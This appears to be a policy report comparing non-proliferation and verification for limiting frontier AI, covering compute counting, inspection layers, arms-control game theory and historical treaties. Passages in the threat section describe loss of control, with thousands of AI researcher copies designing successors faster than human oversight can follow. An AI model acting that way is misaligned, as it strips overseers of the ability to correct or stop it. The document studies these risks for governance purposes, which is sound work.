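# Non-proliferation as a complement or alternative to verification in limiting advanced AI

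## Two ways to limit advanced AI

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that can write text and software, analyse images and carry out long tasks on a computer, whereas older AI systems each did one job. Frontier models are the most capable of them at any given time, and governments and researchers are looking for ways to limit them because of the harm they might do. The two most discussed approaches are non-proliferation and verification. Non-proliferation keeps dangerous AI, or the means of building it, from actors who do not yet have it, for example by banning exports of AI chips. A verification regime is an agreed set of checks by which states confirm that other parties are keeping to limits on AI, such as inspections under a treaty that caps the size of AI projects. Both approaches rely on the same physical facts about how companies build and run these models.

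### Building and running a model

A frontier model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a strength, set by a number called a weight. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The finished list of weights is the model, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it without knowing how its makers produced it.

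*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides training into two stages. Pre-training exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months. Post-training refines the result, for instance by rewarding correct answers to problems in mathematics or programming. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In the field, "compute" means both the calculation involved and the chips that perform it.

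The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that pre-training Beam, a mid-sized model from the company Reflection, took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. The main part of post-training then took about four weeks on some 10,500 GPUs. Around four-fifths of those GPUs were running the model to produce attempts at tasks, and the rest used those attempts to work out how to adjust the model's weights. Many proposed rules depend on the line between training a model and running one, which is therefore less sharp in practice.

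Engineers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate for training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Beam uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion weights at a time and went through 23.8 trillion tokens in pre-training, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, puts the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a hundred times as much. It also found that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Many proposed treaties would put a ceiling on this number.

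Training on such a scale is hard to hide. The largest AI data centre by power can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to the November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that governments can count chips and withhold them, which they cannot easily do with data or algorithms, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. This is why both non-proliferation and verification pay attention to chips.

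Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far fewer chips than training one. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. One copy of Beam needs eight chips at full precision and four when compressed. Kimi K3, which is more than five times Beam's size, needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide from the makers of vLLM, a program for running models. Beam's weights take up about a terabyte, or less than a third of that when compressed, so they fit on a portable drive.

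A state that wants to stop a dangerous model from being created has a few enormous sites to watch. Once the model exists, the state has to control a file and the part of a rack of chips needed to run it.

Large stocks of chips still matter after training, though. The 6,144 GPUs that pre-trained Beam could run about 1,500 four-chip installations of it, each serving dozens of users at once. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the chips used to train a frontier model could afterwards run "millions" of copies. The paper adds that this number would fall a hundredfold if models needed a hundred times more computation for each task. A state with a giant data centre could run enough copies to have something closer to a workforce than the single very capable assistant available to someone with stolen weights and eight chips.

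Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, so nobody needs to steal them. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's computers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, came close behind the best closed models of mid-2026. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a score of 67.5 for the model, against 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can withdraw a closed model or cut off a customer who abuses it, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

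### What each approach asks of a state

In AI policy, non-proliferation usually means export controls on chips, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) extends the idea to models, training data and companies' secret methods. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sketches a licensing scheme for controlling chips. Anyone selling high-end AI chips would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Companies with a good record may be exempt if they report every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to compare the chips there with the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. When an owner writes chips off as obsolete, officials would confirm that they are no longer in use.

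The exporting state has to run this bureaucracy and track what its companies sell. The buyer, often in a third country, has to disclose how many chips it holds and where they are, and its government has to let foreign officials come and count them. But the exporter does not have to open its own data centres to its rivals, and the scheme requires checking only where a chip is and who owns it, not what it is calculating.

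Verification, by contrast, addresses mistrust between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that a state may refuse to hold back its own AI development unless it can trust that others are doing the same, because it could otherwise fall behind them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

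Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one such regime. States would prohibit training above a set amount of compute and move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, with instruments to detect forbidden training. They would also track the production of new chips and restrict research that would let developers reach the same abilities with less compute. Each government would enforce these rules domestically and let other governments verify its compliance.

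A state in such a regime reveals to the governments it trusts least how many chips it has, where they are, and something about what they are used for. It may also have to let outsiders interview its researchers. Barnett expects military data centres to be especially difficult. If states do not trust the monitoring instruments, he writes, they might as a last resort switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it.

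Such access to facilities, chips, code or staff makes verification invasive because it can expose secrets unrelated to compliance. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main obstacle to arms control in general, since monitoring must reveal enough to prove that a state is complying but not so much that it endangers that state. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their work to AI.

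### Spread and restraint

The two examples differ in what inspectors must do, and they also limit different things. Chip licensing limits the spread of a capability to states, groups and individuals that do not yet have it. A cap on training restrains the leading states, which can already build frontier AI themselves, by limiting how far they may develop it. In 2026 these states are chiefly the United States and China.

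Either approach can succeed without achieving the other's goal. Even if no terrorist group or small state ever obtained an advanced chip, American and Chinese companies could keep building more powerful models at full speed. A cap on new training, even if everyone complied with it, would not restrict access to models already on the internet.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability, provides for both verification and non-proliferation. Its members accept limits and verify one another's compliance. Its non-proliferation measures, starting with export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, apply mainly to states that do not join.

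In practice the boundary is unclear, because a state can also deny technology to a leading rival. Hendrycks and colleagues present non-proliferation as a way to keep AI chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states, but their example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that reroutes its chips to China. China can build frontier models, so refusing it chips can at most limit how much AI it builds and runs. Such limits could preserve an existing gap in computing capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest by that measure, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Denying chips to a rival restrains only that rival, without its consent, and whether this works is a separate question from whether export controls keep chips from terrorists.

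### Three threats

Which limit matters depends on the danger being addressed. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish three dangers: rogue actors, rival states, and AI systems that escape human control.

The most familiar danger is misuse by terrorists or criminals. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with limited expertise, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. A capable model could give a similar group the step-by-step guidance it lacks to produce a pathogen or attack a power grid. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. One sufficiently capable model and the few chips needed to run it may be enough for an attack, even if the model is not the best in the world, so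 the danger grows as such models spread to more holders.

In a race between leading states, each may hurry to build stronger AI for fear that the other will gain a decisive military or economic advantage. It may also take risks with safety, or attack the other's projects while it still can. Both sides already have the chips and the engineers, so keeping the technology from everyone else does not reduce their fear of each other. Some assurance about what the other side is doing might reduce it. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead rely on deterrence through mutual threats of sabotage, and reserve non-proliferation for rogue actors.

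Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can no longer stop it. One person outside the leading laboratories might cause this by setting a capable system loose without safeguards, but it could also start in the best-equipped laboratory in the world. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human pace, that together design their own successors. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and human oversight might not keep up. Non-proliferation reduces the number of places where such an accident could happen, but it does not limit the projects with the most compute, which are the most likely to automate AI research first. Limiting those projects requires restraint, and Barnett argues that almost any kind of sustained restraint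 implies international verification, because no state will keep holding back alone.

### The thesis

The case for relying on non-proliferation rests on two claims, that it avoids invasive verification and that it can replace it. A state can guard its own laboratories, license its own exporters and agree with friendly suppliers on whom to refuse, without revealing its secrets to a rival or asking to see the rival's. If inspection is what rivals cannot agree on, non-proliferation removes the biggest obstacle to limiting AI. And if denying access keeps dangerous AI out of dangerous hands, an agreement with inspectors is unnecessary. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. Chip controls may require a good deal of inspection in the countries that buy the chips, if not in the rival state. Or they may require very little and still leave the leading states free to do the most dangerous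 things.

Calling a policy "non-proliferation" leaves open whether it would complement verification or replace it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws lessons on verification from the nuclear field. The best-known agreement in that field, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, combines a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons with international inspections in the states that have renounced them.

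## What verification of AI limits would inspect, and why rivals resist it

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors track nuclear material. An AI agreement would need something equally countable, and most proposals choose the compute used in training, which inspectors can at least try to count in floating-point operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats a limit on training compute as a substitute for a better rule. States might prefer to restrict dangerous AI directly, perhaps by having an international body approve each developer's case that its system is safe, but the science of AI safety is too immature for anyone to define that rule well.

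### Declaring a training run

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes what the counting would involve. In its reference case, the United States and China agree that neither will carry out a training run above a set amount of computation on certain chips without declaring it in advance and having it monitored. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, calls the case demanding, but the agreement is modest, since it lets both states exceed the threshold and only gives each warning of what the other is building.

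Each country's law would require its laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat jointly controlled by the two governments would compare those records with lists of chips and other monitoring, and would ask for access to a site if something did not match. The governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

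To see why the secretariat needs so much information, suppose a company declares a run just below the threshold. The compute in the run is

chips × operations per second that each chip performs × seconds

In the pre-training of Beam, for example, each of the 6,144 GPUs averaged about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. An inspector who knows only the number of chips can work out the most computation they could have done, but needs figures on utilisation, the share of the chips' capacity in use, to work out how much they did. The inspector also has to know how the chips are connected, because thousands of chips can work on one model only if a fast network links them. The same machines can train a model or serve customers, so telling the two uses apart may require inspecting the network traffic or the workload itself, meaning the programs and data on the chips.

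Daley lists the same items: chip inventories, connections, utilisation, network traffic and workloads. He points out that a rival with this information would also learn how quickly the other state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

Even an exact count of training computation would measure danger only roughly. As training methods improve, a run below the threshold can produce a model the threshold was meant to prevent. Models can also gain new abilities by doing more computation each time someone uses them, with no new training run to declare.

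### Six layers of checks

Rules in the European Union, the United States and China already make some developers report on their systems, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside checks. Mauricio Baker and colleagues write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors have to confirm both that declared computing was what its owner said it was and that no undeclared computing took place in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six "layers" that could do this for projects using thousands of chips over several months.

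| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and a rival may not trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
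| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments show how much computing took place, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and the trusted computers do not yet exist |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | A cheating state may pick loyal staff and few of them |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
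| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but until engineers make substantial progress, a determined state could get around the three that rely on hardware.

The sensor layer works like an audit. Meters give the total amount of computing at a site, and the declared jobs have to add up to that total. A shortfall suggests that the site did something else as well. A site could also hide training inside a workload it has declared as inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports progress in detecting this with a power meter outside the chips. The best evasion method the researchers found escaped detection in about one run in seven after a day, and it needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. For network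 taps, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's traffic in a way both sides could trust. Both methods work only at sites the inspectors know about, and the tap design explicitly excludes undeclared chips.

Verification hardware could be ready sooner if it sits outside the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) estimates that engineers might design, build and deploy such devices after as little as several months of focused work. New mechanisms inside the chips would take several years to spread through the world's stock, and a rival could not examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The paper rates rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Little of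 that work had been deployed by late 2026. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need further research and testing.

### Limits on research

Better training methods would undermine a cap on compute, so some proposals, including the draft treaty against superintelligence, also restrict research. Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 mechanisms that could help enforce such restrictions.

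Eight of them target secret projects, and they include whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, sting operations and international search warrants. Scher's model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for surprise searches. It lets inspectors enter any facility in a member state at short notice, although no member has ever invoked this provision.

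Twelve more options apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's leading AI companies. Full-time auditors could work inside them, as resident inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could screen all their code for forbidden research. The most intrusive options would put monitoring software on researchers' computers or have researchers work in secure rooms without personal devices.

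Another five concern declared chips and include checking that a large training run uses no new methods. The last three are non-proliferation measures for models, data and methods. Scher concedes that these do not verify anything in the usual sense, but includes them because they make violations less likely, which gives other states more confidence.

Whistleblower channels, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements by employees would be easy to introduce. Monitoring what chips are doing needs much more research. The hardest problem is that an experiment can use very few chips. Scher cites a finding by Barnett that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

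Inspectors can partly make up for this by watching people, since perhaps only tens of thousands have the skills to advance the most capable AI. That would stop working once AI systems could do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need only chips and a capable model.

### Why states turn down inspection

An arms race is expensive, and both sides would usually be better off agreeing on its likely outcome without paying for the weapons, but they rarely do. A state can remove its rival's fear of cheating by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because of what else the rival would see.

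Their mathematical model has two states. The arming state can build a new weapon, and the monitor wants to prevent it. They are bargaining over how to divide something valuable, such as territory or influence, which is worth 1 in each period. A period runs as follows:

1. The monitor either offers a division or takes costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own. Costly action ends the game.
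2. The arming state opens itself to monitoring or stays closed, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict.
3. After accepting, the arming state decides whether to invest in the weapon. This costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Everyone learns of a success immediately.
4. If the attempt fails, the monitor may still detect it. The probability is τc when the arming state is closed and the monitor has only its own satellites and spies. It rises to τo when the arming state is open.

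Both states value the next period slightly less than the present one, discounting it by a factor δ. Without a deal, the arming state invests in the weapon and stays closed. Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix that it stays closed because openness would help the monitor in a conflict, not to hide the arming, which the monitor expects anyway.

With a deal, the monitor offers a more generous division for as long as it detects no arming. Their Proposition 2 gives the condition under which this can work without inspection:

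δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

*S* is the surplus, the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war. *G* is what the arming state gains if it obtains the weapon, compared with being caught and punished. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat: the chance of success times the gain, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the expected penalty. A state that cheats can lose at most the whole surplus. It loses the surplus if the attempt succeeds, since everyone then knows, or if the attempt fails and the monitor notices.

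Suppose, using invented numbers, that δ is 0.99, λ is 0.05, *k* is 0.1 and *S* is 5. Everything in dispute, now and in the future, is then worth 100, so the surplus is 5% of the total. For a gain of 20, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.89. The penalty is 4.95 × (0.05 + 0.95τc), which reaches 0.89 when τc is about 0.14. The monitor therefore needs about a 14% chance of detecting a failed attempt in each period. For a gain of 80, it needs about 77%.

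| Gain from cheating | Detection needed per period if the surplus is 5 | If the surplus is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 4% |
| 50 | 45% | 20% |
| 80 | 77% | 36% |

A detection rate of 14% can be enough because the weapon takes 20 periods to build on average, which gives the monitor many chances to notice. Faster development raises the required rate. If the chance of success doubles to 0.10 per period, a gain of 20 requires 31% detection instead of 14%. A larger surplus lowers the required rate, so two states that both regarded an AI race as very dangerous could tolerate weaker monitoring.

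In an AI race, both the United States and China would be tempted to cheat. Coe and Vaynman also solve a version of the model in which either side can arm, so a single surplus has to outweigh both states' temptations. With the same numbers and a gain of 20 for each state, the necessary detection rate rises from 14% to 33%. With a gain of 50 for each, it rises to 96%, so each side would need to be almost certain of catching the other in any given period. A gain that large would take a state from about half of everything in dispute to nearly all of it, which is roughly what lasting dominance through AI would mean.

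Satellites and spies are unlikely to provide such certainty, so verification would need inspections. Harack and colleagues think these sources can show the broad outline of a rival's AI effort, such as its investment in chips and power, but not reliably what its data centres are computing.

### How much a monitor may learn

Opening up raises the chance of detection from τc to τo, and the condition above still has to hold. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Their Proposition 3 adds a security requirement:

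1 + δWo − k + δ[λWn + (1 − λ)Vc] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

*Wo* is what the monitor could expect from a conflict if it used what its inspectors had learned. *Wn* is what the arming state could expect from a conflict once it had the weapon. *Vc* is what that state would get with no deal. The right-hand side is the value of everything in dispute.

Suppose that in a conflict today the monitor could expect 85 points out of 100 and the arming state 10, with 5 lost in the fighting. The new weapon would raise the arming state's share to 90, a gain of 80. With the other numbers as before, the deal survives only if *Wo* is no higher than about 86.1, which is 1.1 points above the monitor's current 85. If inspection improves the monitor's prospects by more than that, the monitor would do better to break the deal and attack. The arming state knows this, so it will not let the inspectors in. If the weapon offered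 a gain of only 20, the margin would be 4.1 points.

A larger prize therefore makes agreement harder in two ways. The arming state becomes more willing to walk out and arm, so the monitor has to see more. The monitor must also offer the arming state more to stay, and then has less to lose by ending the deal itself, so the arming state can safely show less. No agreement is possible if the monitor has to see more than the arming state can safely show.

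In this model, whether the two states can reach a deal depends on what the inspectors learn by accident. Coe and Vaynman show that if the inspectors learned nothing of military value, the states could always find a deal, however great the prize.

Daley is less hopeful that a state clearly ahead would agree to mutual warning, which appeals to two governments that are unsure whether a lead will last. A leader that expects permanent dominance has no reason to join, because giving warning would weaken its position. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitor could still win such a state over with a good enough offer, but only because both sides know all the odds and pay-offs. Washington and Beijing do not know whether AI will bring lasting dominance, and a leader convinced that it will may want more than its rival would ever concede.

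### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test their theory on three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to conceal weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons to hide, and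 in 2003 the United States invaded.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships through treaties without inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow their progress. Any limit on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, because a factory that made civil aircraft could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections in order to watch Germany, but Britain refused. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want anyone to see the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen the shortage, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

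In 1964 the United States proposed to the Soviet Union that both countries freeze their numbers of missiles and bombers and allow inspections to check the freeze. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately decided they did not want Soviet inspectors in their factories either. By the time the two countries agreed on limits in the SALT I talks the following decade, satellites had made inspectors unnecessary. According to Coe and Vaynman, the negotiators switched from limiting missiles to limiting silos and submarines because satellites could count those but not missiles.

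The test ban of 1963 followed the same pattern. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the Soviet Union regarded compulsory inspections as espionage. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year in 1963, while the United States asked for seven. The treaty the two countries eventually signed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

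These cases show that officials worried about spying, but they don't quite show that the worry caused each agreement to fail. Governments also bluffed. The United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that if inspection had been harmless, leaders could have satisfied their sceptics at home by agreeing to more of it.

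But Daley, following the historian of verification Nancy Gallagher, gives politics a larger role. The figures of three and seven inspections reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a seismological finding. Opponents of a full test ban also pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, but the opponents assumed the worst. Daley expects similar arguments over how large an undeclared training run inspectors must be able to detect, and how soon.

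### Where AI chips fall

Inspectors got into nuclear plants but not aircraft factories. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, attribute such differences to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and it determines how closely inspectors must look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how much else inspectors would see.

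Long-range missiles in silos are easy to recognise and have few uses, so states could limit them easily. Warships are also easy to recognise but are part of a large shipping industry, and states limited them by relying on their own intelligence. Nuclear technology is less widely used, but its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the rest of a country's forces. Cyber weapons and drones are both hard to distinguish from civilian technology and widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where agreements almost always fail, and they expect AI to end up there.

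Daley places frontier AI chips somewhere in between. A large cluster is easier to find than a biology laboratory, but the same chips inside it may serve commercial customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the military, so they score about as badly on integration as a technology can.

How distinguishable they are depends on the rule. If a treaty banned only military AI, inspectors would have to work out the purpose of each program. If it covered every large training run, civilian or military, they would only have to tell training from other work, and the power-meter experiments suggest that this is feasible at a known site. A broad rule would make AI chips more like warships in this respect, though inspectors would still see a great deal unrelated to compliance.

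### Checks that reveal less

Engineers have eased the trade-off before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which was built in the same factory and had an identical first stage. Opening every canister would have exposed the secrets of a legal weapon, so American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed, and little else. Coe and Vaynman credit such limited inspection with making the treaty possible. Soviet officials watched the scanner closely and later complained that its images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

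Harack and colleagues propose a digital counterpart. While a data centre works, it produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that can later be used to check that a file hasn't changed but don't reveal its content. The owner later sends the code, model and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and secured together. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments and test whether they comply with the rules, and only the result leaves the building. The commitments could come from "confidential computing", a feature of some existing chips that keeps data hidden during processing, or from new devices in the network.

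If this worked, a state could show that it was complying without handing over its models or methods. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* similarly concluded in 2023 that verifying AI limits need not be harder than some of the verification already achieved in nuclear arms control, provided there are affordable, privacy-preserving ways to check hardware and an initial system is in place before a crisis.

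The tools for this kind of verification are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it the most technically demanding kind of hardware governance, and cites an assessment that nobody can currently verify a workload in detail without seeing the customer's code or data, though confidential computing is getting closer. The scheme would also still require inspectors. Harack and colleagues assume that both states inspect all the hardware involved and then monitor it continuously for tampering. The secrets inside the computers may be safe, but the rival still learns where the sites are and how many chips they hold. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments limit this damage by building AI data centres well away from sensitive military equipment.

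Daley doubts that keeping a disclosure narrow limits what rivals can learn from it. A series of reports that say only "compliant" may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival can combine them with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, and can store everything until better AI can analyse it. States will judge each disclosure by the worst that anyone might one day infer from it, so they will reveal less. That leaves more doubt about compliance, and the other side will demand more access. Better monitoring technology can therefore make agreement harder, because the analysis used to detect cheating also extracts secrets.

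He does not reject privacy-preserving checks, but he wants the inspected state to be able to confirm for itself what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, which he calls filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six small verification tasks, but no one has shown that the methods would work across a whole treaty against a hostile government. Cryptography also cannot determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

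Daley recommends that laboratories, chipmakers and government agencies start testing candidate verification systems together before their governments commit to positions. The nearest precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing much of the monitoring system for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

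## The argument that non-proliferation can do without inspecting rivals

If rivals will not let each other's inspectors in, they could choose a goal that needs no inspectors. Keeping dangerous AI away from outsiders, the states, groups and individuals that do not yet have it, looks like such a goal, because each leading state may want it for its own sake. The argument has four steps:

1. All the leading states lose if outsiders obtain dangerous AI.
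2. Each leading state can prevent this by controlling its own exports, companies and territory.
3. A state that lets the technology slip out harms itself as well as its rival, so it has its own reason to be careful.
4. Therefore neither has to open its laboratories to the other.

In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, a state that cheats successfully gains a weapon, so its rival needs a way to catch it. In the argument for non-proliferation without inspections, cheating is supposed to harm the state that cheats.

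### Whether the leading states share the harm

How much rivals share the risks of proliferation depends on the capability. An engineered pathogen released in one country would soon reach others, and an AI system that nobody can control would threaten every government. But the user of a hacking tool picks the target. If a criminal group used an advanced model against American hospitals, China would lose little, and some Chinese officials might see an advantage.

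Hendrycks and colleagues list three critical capabilities in *Superintelligence Strategy*: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. The argument fits virology best and cyberattack worst. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr likewise picks terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons as a risk on which Washington and Beijing could coordinate, although he expects little trust between them otherwise. Rivals therefore do share an interest in non-proliferation, but it applies better to specific capabilities than to advanced AI in general.

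### Whether each can act alone

A government has the legal power to restrict its own exporters and laboratories without a rival's permission, but whether it succeeds depends on what the rival does, because outsiders need only one source. If American companies kept every model closed, anyone could still download Kimi K3 from its Chinese developer. Laboratories in third countries, such as Mistral in France, could also supply models, and the United States needs Taiwan's cooperation to control the most advanced chips.

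Governments may also fail to control what happens at home. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States. Few of these companies could keep out a foreign intelligence service. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax". Even secretive agencies can fail to protect their tools. In 2017 hackers published an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency, and other hackers soon used it to do billions of dollars of damage worldwide.

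The United States and China can each act against proliferation on their own, but neither can succeed unless the other also acts. Each therefore has a stake in how well the other's laboratories guard their models.

### Whether self-interest is enough

A government might let a model spread on purpose, for example by giving it to a client state to make trouble for a rival. The danger to the patron looks small, because a client that depends on its patron for chips and updates is unlikely to turn the model against it. But the patron would have to rely on the client's security as well as its own to protect the model.

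According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking agree that Chinese experts see long-term value in open models, even less powerful ones, because they help China capture "global AI network power". If developers around the world build their products on Chinese models, China gains influence over what they use next. A company that is behind its competitors also has a commercial reason to give away the kind of model they sell.

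A simple calculation shows when such gains would outweigh the danger. Let *g* be what the state gains by letting a model spread. Let *D* be the harm it can expect to suffer itself if outsiders get the capability, and *q* the probability that they will get it from someone else anyway. Spreading the model then adds only (1 − *q*)*D* to the state's expected losses, so self-interest holds it back if

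(1 − q)D > g

Suppose, for illustration, that *D* is 10 and *g* is 3. The state holds back as long as it estimates *q* to be below 70%. If it thinks its rival's laboratories are so insecure that *q* is 80%, the added harm is only 2, and the state benefits from releasing the model. If most of the harm would fall on the rival, so that *D* is 2, the state benefits from releasing it even when outsiders have no other source.

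Self-restraint therefore depends partly on what each state believes about the other. Inspections are meant to solve this problem, but it is milder here. A state cannot hide an open release, because anyone can download the model, and its rival can test it the same day. Secret transfers and weak security are harder to detect, but intelligence agencies might notice them, and the two governments could tell each other something about how they protect weights without letting anyone into a laboratory. The conclusion that neither state has to open its laboratories holds for capabilities that threaten both, as long as each believes the other is preventing their spread.

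### *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made this shared interest part of a larger plan in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their plan concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. They considered but rejected an international moratorium on dangerous AI development, arguing that armed forces want the very capabilities that would trigger the moratorium and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective.

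The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* has three parts. Non-proliferation keeps chips and dangerous models from rogue actors. Competitiveness means building up a country's economy and armed forces through AI, for instance by making more chips at home. Deterrence deals with the superpowers through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

MAIM rests on governments' fear of being at the mercy of any rival that gains sole control of superintelligence, whatever that rival has promised. A government with this fear would watch its rival's projects and disrupt any that looked like a bid for dominance, starting with small, covert interference and moving towards open and more damaging attacks if the rival pressed on. If both governments expect this, neither should try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states are already close to this position, since frontier AI depends on huge data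 centres that are hard to hide or protect. They want governments to make it safer by discussing which projects they would find intolerable, agreeing on the steps of escalation, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

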